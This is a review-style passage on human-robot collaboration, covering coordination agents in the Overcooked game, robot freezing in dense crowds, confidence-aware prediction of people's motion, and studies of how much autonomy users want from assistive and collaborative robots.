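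Pessimism can still be the worse mistake. In the arch game, a robot wastes 4 units of energy if it wrongly avoids the person, but only 2 if it wrongly trusts them. Which mistake is worse in practice depends on how far real people depart from each model and on what happens when they do.

### Partners who do not play their part

Carroll and colleagues studied misplaced trust in Overcooked, the kitchen game in which Gitelson and colleagues later tested their robot's requests on a simulated partner. Two cooks have 400 time steps to fill pots with three onions each, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, earning 20 points per soup. Some agents learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, and others practised in a small population of similar agents. Both kinds in effect expect a partner who plays as they do. Another agent practised with a model of a human player, a neural network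 trained to imitate recordings of people cooking together. The researchers had only about 16 recordings per kitchen and set aside half of them to build a separate stand-in for people.

The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent as a partner. Overall, people scored significantly more with the agent trained with the human model than with either alternative. That agent was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two, where the human model was poor or the training had gone badly.

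In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for a person who was busy filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People also learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which probably explains why the gap was smaller than in simulation. The team's score leaves out the effort of adapting, so it understates the harm done by the wrong model.

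Carroll and colleagues tried a planner that recomputed the best joint plan after every move, but its score still dropped sharply with the stand-in, largely because it planned for a much faster partner. This is compatible with Dragan's report that replanning helped people and robots visit targets, because that study compared replanning with a fixed joint plan, not with a model of real human play. A planner that used the wrong human model could do even worse, because it and its partner often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game.

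The researchers also discarded 41 of 300 possible games. In some, the player did nothing or stopped early, but in many the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. With the discarded games included, the human-trained agent's lead over the population-trained one was still significant, and its lead over plain self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The players who watched or obstructed the agent are the closest the study comes to the adversary that worst-case planners assume. A robot in a public place would have to handle such people too.

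Practice with the human model may have helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied play. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population-trained agents had some variety and still failed, but later work suggests that the right kind of variety does help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle partners with deliberately different habits and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of the four agents tested to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, though the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045).

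Practicing with a variety of efficient partners doesn't prepare an agent for people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game. Tomato soup took many extra moves, so all the practice partners had learned to cook onion soup. When a person who preferred tomatoes started a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it. Its model was wrong about the person's goal, which is the kind of error assistance games are meant to correct.

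Researchers have since built agents that adjust to a partner during play, such as the one in *CooT* (2025). The original finding has also held in Minecraft, where Laidlaw and colleagues' assistants did worst when they had trained with a partner that simply maximised the reward. It is less clear whether the best remedy is human recordings, more varied practice or adaptation during play.

### Robots that freeze in a crowd

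The opposite mistake is to expect nothing from a person who would have made way. Trautman and Krause described its best-known form in 2010 as the freezing robot problem, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the full argument. A robot that predicts each pedestrian separately becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. In a standard tracking model, the uncertainty grows at each step according to

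$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t\,A^{\top} + W,$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the uncertainty about the person's position and speed $t$ steps ahead, $A$ describes how they normally move, and $W$ is the random variation that each step adds.

Suppose two people walk towards the robot side by side, 3 metres apart, and each second of prediction adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres to each person's predicted sideways position. If the robot keeps clear of everything within two standard deviations, the gap it can use after $t$ seconds is $3 - 1.2\sqrt{t}$ metres. The gap is 1.8 metres after one second, 0.6 after four, and zero after a little over six. The people are still 3 metres apart, but a robot that will meet them in seven seconds finds no way through. With more people, every path closes and the robot stops or makes a long detour.

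Trautman argues that better predictions alone cannot solve this problem. Even if the robot knew everyone's path exactly, it would have to fit its own path into the remaining space, which each extra person can only reduce. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, for example, would still block a corridor. Pedestrians get through such crowds because each of them makes a little room.

Trautman therefore predicts the robot and the people together:

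$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \prod_i p(f_i \mid z_i)\,\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\Big(1 - \alpha\, e^{-|f_i(\tau) - f_j(\tau)|/2h^2}\Big).$$

The first product gives the probability of each agent's path $f_i$ on its own, given the observations $z_i$, and includes the robot as one of the agents. The other factors make a combination of paths less probable if two agents come close at any time $\tau$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect, and $h$ sets the safety margin. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, which may have two people moving apart and the robot passing between them. Trautman later applied the same idea to the wheelchair and the pillar.

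The model assumes that people will share the work of avoiding a collision. Trautman rejects the stronger assumption that they will clear the way for whatever path the robot picks, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. If someone doesn't move aside, the robot's observations come to outweigh the assumed cooperation as it gets closer, and it goes around them.

### Lunchtime at Caltech

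In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria over about three months. They completed 488 runs, using different planners and human remote operators, in which the robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot.

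| How the robot predicted people | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperating, with one goal each | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperating, with several possible goals each | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column is recalculated from the researchers' counts for each level of crowding, because the cooperative planners happened to run in thinner crowds. The best one made 69% of its runs in the three least crowded bands, compared with 41% for the planner without cooperation. Applying each planner's failure rates to the same mix of crowds shrinks the advantage from about threefold to twofold, so the cooperation model still appears to prevent about half the failures. The adjusted figures are rough because some bands contain only two or three runs.

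The planner that did not model cooperation lost time and also made the robot more dangerous. It often crept along the walls to keep away from people, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. A simpler reactive planner was safe by design, but it stopped making progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the predictive planners failed consistently, even with a model of cooperation, because people had no room to make way.

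An operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably influenced the crowd. People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. They overlooked the first version in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a torso-like shape, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Even then, not everyone cooperated. When the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path, one visitor moved round with it and kept in front of it.

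### Is missing cooperation really the cause?

Researchers still explain freezing differently. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists growing uncertainty as a cause alongside Trautman's explanation, while *Beyond Omakase* (2025) attributes freezing to inflated safety zones around pedestrians and calls it an ongoing challenge. These accounts are easy to reconcile, because growing uncertainty can freeze a robot by itself, but removing that uncertainty doesn't always free the robot.

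A more serious challenge is that some robots perform well without predicting cooperation. *Winding Through* (2021) used a crude forecast, in which everyone keeps walking at their current velocity, but rewarded the robot for paths that help it and a pedestrian get past each other quickly. In simulated and real crowds, the robot was significantly safer than several more sophisticated systems and about as efficient. Designers can apparently build cooperation into the robot's objective as well as into its forecast of other people.

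Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, compared this forecast with a neural network on a real robot. In the cooperative condition, three people and the robot crossed a small room normally. An "aggressive" person walked straight ahead and left all the avoiding to the robot, and a "distracted" one crossed the room and suddenly turned back. The average errors, in centimetres, were:

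| Behaviour | Network, 20 guesses | Network, one guess | Constant velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 26 | 36 | 39 |
| Aggressive | 28 | 39 | 33 |
| Distracted | 35 | 50 | 46 |

The 20-guess version probably benefits from being scored only on its best guess. With one guess, the network predicted better than the constant-velocity forecast only when people cooperated, as most pedestrians in its training data had. More importantly, Poddar and colleagues found no difference between the three forecasts in how safely or quickly the robot moved. The controller replanned ten times a second, so it could probably correct most errors before they mattered.

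The largest of these studies disputes the value of cooperation models directly. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse work in pairs, building towers of blocks at six small tables while a robot drove between them. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which differed only in their model of people:

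- The robot did not perceive people at all.
- It expected them to stand still.
- It expected them to keep their current velocity.
- A neural network predicted their paths.
- CoHAN, a planner partly from LAAS, optimised the robot's and the people's paths together, as Khambhaita and Alami's does.

The cooperative model did no better than the simpler ones. People often did not return the robot's cooperation, which made its performance worse. Forecasts with a lower average error did not reliably lead to better navigation. When the robot moved more efficiently, it often made people less efficient and less comfortable.

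This result and the cafeteria result can both be true, because the studies differ in two ways. The tower builders were working in a tight space, so stepping aside inconvenienced them, and they may have expected a robot that was only monitoring them to wait. Stratton and colleagues also used a controller that penalises coming close to people but doesn't forbid it. Such a robot takes a worse path when its forecast is poor, whereas one with a strict limit on risk may find no path. So freezing depends on the robot's rule for handling risk as well as on its model of people.

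*Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) similarly criticises cooperative planners for often taking cooperation for granted, although robots and pedestrians can only watch each other and have no explicit way to agree. It is also unclear how far any of the results extend. According to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations in dense crowds neither report controlled densities nor test the robot in denser crowds than it trained on. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) avoids much of the problem by having the robot follow people through the crowd, who do the difficult part of the navigation.

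### Noticing that a forecast no longer fits

A robot can also go wrong by trusting a prediction that used to be accurate. For example, someone who has walked straight to the door every day may swerve around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see, while the robot keeps planning for the straight path. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot continuously check how well its model explains the person's movements. The model has the same form as the one Malik and colleagues use for people who make mistakes. The probability $P(u \mid x; \beta)$ of a human action $u$ in situation $x$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$, where $Q(x,u)$ is higher for actions that bring the person to their presumed goal more directly. Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is, but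 Fisac and colleagues use it as the robot's confidence in its model, since a person who seems irrational may just know about the coffee. At $\beta = 0$ the model assigns every action the same probability, and at high values it assigns almost all the probability to the best one.

The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after every observed action:

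$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta} P(u \mid x; \hat\beta)\, b(\hat\beta)}.$$

For a made-up example with only two values, 0 and 2, suppose the person can step straight ahead, left or right, and a sideways step always makes their route 1 metre longer. With $\beta = 2$, the model gives a probability of 0.79 to the step ahead and 0.11 to each side. With $\beta = 0$, it gives each of them one third. If the robot starts out undecided between the two values, the updates are:

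| What the robot has seen | Probability that $\beta = 2$ | Forecast: ahead | Forecast: each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| One step ahead | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| One step to the side | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Two steps to the side | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

After two unexpected moves, the forecast is nearly uniform, and the robot leaves more room on both sides. A long run of good predictions delays this change. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.95 that its model is good, it takes three sideways steps to bring that probability below one half. To limit the delay, Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities move slowly back towards equal values, so that old observations count for less.

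They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. The drone had to cross the same room with an estimated collision risk of at most 1% at any point on its path. They compared the adaptive drone with one that always had high confidence ($\beta = 10$) and one that always had low confidence ($\beta = 0.05$). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people avoided a spill the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two did and arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive drone was no safer but several seconds faster.

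The people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone, and the model also assumes they don't. That assumption suits a small drone in a large room. In a crowd, the same method could contribute to freezing, because each unexpected movement widens the robot's forecast of where people might go and leaves fewer gaps it can use. The method protects people from the robot's misplaced trust in its forecast by making the robot more cautious, so it works best where the robot has room to go elsewhere. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster calculations.

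### Which error is worse

The errors differ in whether anyone can undo them, who pays for them and whether the robot can find out in time:

| The robot's error | Can anyone undo it? | Who usually pays? | Can the robot notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects cooperation that does not come | Wasted moves, yes; an injury or a block out of reach, no | The person, who has to adapt or step aside | Yes, but sometimes only after the damage |
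| Expects nothing from someone who would have helped | The robot can change its plan, but the lost time is gone | The robot's owner or user | Rarely |
| Trusts a forecast that has stopped fitting | Only if enough distance remains | The person in the robot's path | Yes, if it keeps checking |

A moving robot arm or car with a wrong model of a person can injure someone who may not have agreed to the risk. That is reason enough to add a safety layer based on reachable sets, even when the layer slows the robot down.

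When errors waste only effort, the last column of the table is a reason for less caution. Suppose the arch-building robot does the same job every day, and people would intervene on one day in ten if it built near them. Building out of reach takes 5 units instead of an average of 1.6, so the robot wastes 3.4 units a day. It also never learns how often people would intervene, because they can't intervene when it builds out of reach. A single attempt near the person risks 2 extra units but gives the robot some evidence. A robot that stops whenever a crowd approaches has the same problem, since it never sees whether people would make room for a moving robot.

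Sometimes the user, rather than a company, bears the consequences of a robot's caution. A guide robot that freezes in a crowd leaves a blind person standing there. The system in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) left the decision to the user when the robot couldn't find another route. The user then knows the robot is stuck and can do something about it, such as asking people to let them through.

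### An experiment that could decide between the models

Stratton and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, because the same people worked with every model in the same controller. But none of their five robots planned for the worst case or tracked its own confidence. A better test of the positions in this debate would use a task like the arch game, with one robot arm, one safety layer and five planners: a joint plan with replanning, a worst-case strategy, a fixed probability of intervention, minimum regret, and a prediction whose confidence changes. Five is about the limit, since pilot participants in the 2026 study got tired with more. *CooT* did have people play with seven agents in each kitchen, but on a screen.

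Participants would need a task of their own that sometimes required the robot's blocks, so that cooperating with the robot could hinder their own work. The researchers would have to vary the penalty for an intervention, for example from 5 to 7 to 10 units, because the best strategy changes with it. They should record the robot's effort and the person's separately, balance the order in which participants work with each planner, and include players who obstruct the robot for fun. Several sessions per person would show whether an early advantage lasts once people know the robot.

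With 80 participants, such a study could estimate how often people intervene to within about 11 percentage points. In the arch game, that is precise enough to tell which side of the table is better on average, unless the true rate is close to two thirds. The study could not settle the question of injuries, because even 400 trials without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 130, which is far too high for a robot that works beside people every day.

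## Whether people want the robot to plan for them

The arch game counts only the robot's energy, so it leaves out any burden on a person who has to keep their hands off the blocks. Suppose that burden is equivalent to $r$ units of energy. Building near the person with their cooperation then totals $1 + r$ units, compared with 5 for building out of their reach, so the joint plan is better only if $r$ is below 4. Gitelson and colleagues' complaint that joint plans suppress human autonomy is strongest if $r$ is large. Experiments on how much people mind being restricted have given conflicting results, partly because they restricted people in different ways.

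### A robot that hands out the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, had 24 people assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The work consisted of eight kits of parts, and someone had to fetch, inspect and build each one. The robot could only fetch. Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order, with these average times in seconds:

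| Who assigned the tasks | Assigning | Assembling | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant, for everyone | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| The participant for themselves, the robot for the others | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot, for everyone | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer an arrangement between these two. One participant wrote that "comparing times and planning for three agents was a headache for me". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let them override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

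The third arrangement is close to a joint plan. A scheduling program assigned each participant's tasks based on their speed in a practice round, and signaled when to start each one. But the program also set the order of work and gave the starting signals in the other two arrangements, so every participant worked under some direction. Participants who assigned all the tasks also had to do it on a blank sheet of paper, which took about five minutes, so they may have disliked the chore more than the authority. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people may care more about how smoothly the team works than about how much authority they have.

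In a second experiment, a human co-leader replaced the robot and pretended to work out the schedule on paper, while the same program actually produced it. The choice of arrangement affected people's ratings much less than it had with the robot. When people chose their own tasks with the robot, they took on about 12% more work than the program would have given them, compared with about 11% less with the human co-leader. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own tasks take and overestimate how long a teammate needs, especially if the teammate is a robot. Someone who keeps work for themselves may therefore just be misjudging how long the robot would take.

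The participants were students and young professionals who had no reason to fear for their jobs, and they worked with the robot for only one 90-minute session. Later studies of task assignment give more evidence that people want a say. In 2020, Tausch and Kluge compared tasks assigned by a manager, by a robot and by the participants themselves, and a 2017 study by Gombolay and others took account of which types of task people preferred. *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, by Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, reports that both studies found that having a say significantly improved people's view of the collaboration. *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, by Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024), describes a co-assembly study in which participants wanted to make the decisions and do the thinking themselves. It also cites a warehouse-picking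 study in which productivity was higher when the person led and accuracy was higher when the person followed the robot.

### A partner with settings

Adjusting two settings takes much less effort than scheduling three workers. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) recruited 116 people online to play Overcooked, the soup-making game, with an AI partner whose habits a player could change. In training, the partner earned a bonus $\omega$ each time it did a particular chore, on top of the shared reward for each soup. The value of $\omega$ varied at random between games. Because the partner could observe $\omega$, it learned to do the chore when $\omega$ was positive and avoid it when $\omega$ was negative. To encourage or discourage a chore, a player only had to set $\omega$ to 1 or −1.

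Everyone played with three versions of this partner. With one, they chose the settings for delivering dishes and for putting onions in pots before each round. With another, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the third the settings were hidden. The researchers estimated how each version changed people's ratings on a 21-point scale, compared with hidden settings and after accounting for the score:

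| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible but fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings was enough to make the partner predictable, but people enjoyed working with it more only if they had chosen the settings themselves. They valued that choice slightly more than one extra dish. When people could pick a partner for a final round, the researchers' model predicted that most would pick the adjustable one in all five kitchens. Choosing the settings also raised expectations. People rated a partner lower when it seemed to ignore its settings, and their ratings of how effective and enjoyable it was fell further when they had chosen those settings.

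In three of the kitchens, players tended to encourage one chore and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people gave up points for a more predictable partner. But players had only three rounds to try nine combinations of settings before their final choice, so some may not have known which was best.

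None of these partners told the player what to do, so the experiment shows that people like to direct a robot but doesn't test whether they mind a robot directing them. Someone could easily want both a partner they can adjust and a schedule they don't have to write.

### A robot that works out who wants to lead

Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, a group at the University of Waterloo, designed a planner that estimates each person's preference. The person and the robot can both choose tasks for themselves and assign tasks to each other. For a task that would take the person $t_H$ seconds and the robot $t_R$, the planner compares

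$$C_H = p_f\,t_H + (1-p_f)\,c_f \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_R = t_R + p_e\,c_e,$$

leaving out a term for tasks that are already on the person's tray. $C_H$ is the cost of assigning the task to the person, and $C_R$ is the cost of the robot doing it. The planner estimates $p_f$, the person's preference for following, and $p_e$, their rate of mistakes, from what they do. The penalty $c_f$ is for directing someone who would rather lead, so it plays the same part as $r$ in the arch game. The penalty $c_e$ is for leaving an error-prone person without direction.

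As a made-up example, let the person need 10 seconds and the robot 20, with $c_f = 60$ and $c_e = 40$. If this were the only task left, the robot would decide as follows:

| The person | $C_H$ | $C_R$ | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes to follow and is accurate ($p_f = 0.9$, $p_e = 0.1$) | 15 | 24 | Assigns the task to the person |
| Likes to lead and is accurate ($p_f = 0.3$, $p_e = 0.1$) | 45 | 24 | Does the task itself |
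| Likes to lead and makes many mistakes ($p_f = 0.3$, $p_e = 0.8$) | 45 | 52 | Assigns the task to the person |

The robot lets people lead until their mistakes set the work back too far. The first test used simulated people, with ten runs for each type. For accurate people who liked to lead, the work took 142 seconds, compared with 134 with a robot that ignored both their preference and their mistakes. For the least accurate ones, it took 162 seconds instead of 192. The simulation can't show whether the accurate people would have thought leading was worth the extra 8 seconds.

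In the 2024 study, 48 people, nearly all of them students, did a similar job with a real robot. They had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of 20 coloured blocks, then recreated it using a sheet that gave two possible colours for some of the places. In interviews afterwards, 37 leaned towards leading, 7 towards following and 4 towards neither. But on the pattern they found hardest, they chose significantly fewer tasks for themselves and let the robot direct more of the work. They preferred to lead partly because the robot was slow. Some said that in a longer job, or with the blocks further apart, they would hand over more of the work to avoid walking, even if it took longer.

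All 48 participants worked with the adaptive robot, so the study does not show that they liked it better than one that always led. They reported less frustration and mental effort than when they had worked alone, but the solo round always came first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The researchers also deliberately made it awkward to refuse a task from the robot. Participants had to accept the task on a tablet and then hand it back, so they may sometimes have followed the robot reluctantly.

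### Help that saves effort without pleasing people

Someone who cannot pick up a cup unaided is choosing between different amounts of help. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani and colleagues expected people to prefer hindsight optimisation, but participants tended to prefer blending, even though they knew it was slower. The result surprised the researchers because earlier studies had linked satisfaction closely to speed, even when people gave up control. One user complained that the arm did unexpected things. Another disliked hindsight optimisation at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

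The participants in the 2015 experiment all had experience in robotics, so their preferences may differ from those of people who need such an arm. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained and tested ten people with spinal cord injuries for one or two hours a week over three weeks. An earlier conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, describes the set-up. The participants used a robot arm to fetch six household objects from two shelves. One group steered the gripper with separate commands for each direction and rotation. The other group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it.

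The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of the arm's effect on users' lives was 2.00 in the automatic group and 2.19 in the manual group. With so few people, the ratings are practically tied, and each person used only one mode, so nobody could compare the two. In exit interviews, users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, and those who steered it said they liked being in charge. The conference paper describes the automatic mode as faster. But according to the 2012 paper, the times were comparable by the end of the three weeks, and the manual users had become much quicker with practice.

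The two groups may also have judged failure differently. In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks tended strongly to be less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), but in the manual group this tendency was weak (−0.30). People seem to forgive their own mistakes more easily than a robot's, though a handful of users is only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a robot that takes over has to be very reliable before users like it as much as one they control themselves, even if they control it poorly.

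### Dinner with one command

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studied robot-assisted feeding with ten people who had mobility impairments and used powered wheelchairs. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose a piece of fruit, how the fork should pick it up, when it should approach and at what angle it should enter the mouth. In each partially autonomous mode, the robot took over one of the last three decisions. In some trials, the researchers deliberately made the robot make mistakes. Another eight people with impairments watched videos of the modes and rated them online.

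Neither group showed a significant preference between low and partial autonomy. The ten who ate with the robot thought the low-autonomy mode took more effort than the fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but automating a single decision didn't reduce that effort. They would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time.

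The paper's abstract concludes that more autonomy is not always better, but finding no difference among ten people is weak evidence for that. In a simple vote between two modes, nine of the ten would have to agree for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. An average can also mislead because participants wanted different things. One disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, then have the robot "decide everything else" except the speed. Another preferred autonomy for most things but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after an error. The six participants with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings than the other four, who seem to have expected more of the robot.

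Designers can let each user set how much the robot helps. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) reports a pilot study in which 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, each tuned a robot arm's assistance, and all of them settled on a setting. The method doesn't need a formula for what users want, because users weigh speed, effort and control themselves.

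### Why the answers differ

Deciding is also a burden, and the studies that found people happy to follow had often made deciding hard. In the arch game, if the person needs the near blocks half the time, knowing in advance saves the robot 1 unit on average. Asking them is worthwhile only if the burden of answering is less than that. Choosing two settings before a round is probably easy enough, but spending five minutes with pencil and paper is probably too much.

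Limited ability and fatigue also make people more willing to let the robot lead. The Waterloo participants gave the robot some of the lead when their memory failed, and expected to give it more when tired. One of the feeding participants had access to a robot arm without any autonomy and estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to steer a piece of fruit to his mouth with it. Trials in the study averaged a minute and a half, a large enough difference to leave little reason to prefer full control.

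How much autonomy people want a robot to have also depends on the stakes, though their stated preferences don't always predict their choices. Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues describe a study of household robots in which participants wanted the robot to have less autonomy for critical jobs such as making a doctor's appointment. Participants said they generally preferred to be in control, but leaned towards the autonomous robot when it was carrying biscuits from the kitchen.

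It probably also matters whose plan it is. The Lego model belonged to the experimenters, so participants had no personal reason to build it one way rather than another, whereas a meal belongs to the person eating it. Even the participant who wanted one command kept control of the food and the speed, and left the angle of the fork to the robot. Players in the cooking game likewise chose their partner's priorities and left the individual moves to it. Perhaps people mainly want to choose the goal and the few details they can feel, and mind much less who works out the steps. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied control of the goal and control of the steps separately. If it is right, a joint plan that serves the person's own goal restricts them far less than one that serves somebody else's, even if both dictate every step.

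Preferences also change with experience. Trust in the Waterloo robot rose over the session, and at least one user came to like hindsight optimisation more. But users with spinal cord injuries who controlled the robot manually also got faster with practice, which weakens the case for automation. Early ratings could therefore undervalue either automated or manual control.

### Liking a robot and being well served by it

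In the Lego experiment, people liked the fastest arrangement best. In the hindsight-optimisation study, speed and preference did not match, so a designer has to decide which to follow. If someone would rather steer the fork themselves and take longer over dinner, it's hard to see why anyone else should object. In a warehouse, a picker's mistakes affect the customer, so the picker's preference is one consideration among several.

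Satisfaction is a poor guide to which mode would serve people best when their alternative is very bad. One feeding participant acknowledged the robot's limitations and said that using it "totally beats going hungry". A person in that position may give high ratings to any mode that works. Asking people about control over the robot can also miss the kind of control they value most. The participant who wanted to give one command also said how important it was to do "every little thing" without help. A robot that decides how to hold the fork gives this person less control over the fork but makes them much less dependent on a caregiver.

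People's willingness to follow the robot doesn't prove that it serves them well, either. In the experiment with two bottles on a table, many people gave way to the robot though they knew of no reason to. A planner that treated this compliance as evidence that $r$ is zero would restrict the most accommodating people the most.

### What a few afternoons cannot show

The three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries was the longest here, but its participants used the arm only in supervised weekly sessions. Gombolay and colleagues call for long-term research with manufacturing workers, because people who work with a robot every day for years may come to care about which jobs it gives them. Work on assistive arms still relies heavily on volunteers who don't need one. *SAPS* (2026), which blends a user's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, used 14 able-bodied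 participants aged 18 to 37 for its main study and added a case study in one user's home.

The open questions are about use at home. A feeding arm that stayed with its user for three months could offer both a one-command mode and a step-by-step mode and record which one the user picked at each meal. Two meals a day would give about 180 choices per person, enough to see whether someone wants more control when eating with friends, less when tired, or a different balance once they know how the arm behaves. The researchers should also record how much people eat and how often a caregiver has to step in, since a user could enjoy controlling the arm but eat only half the meal.
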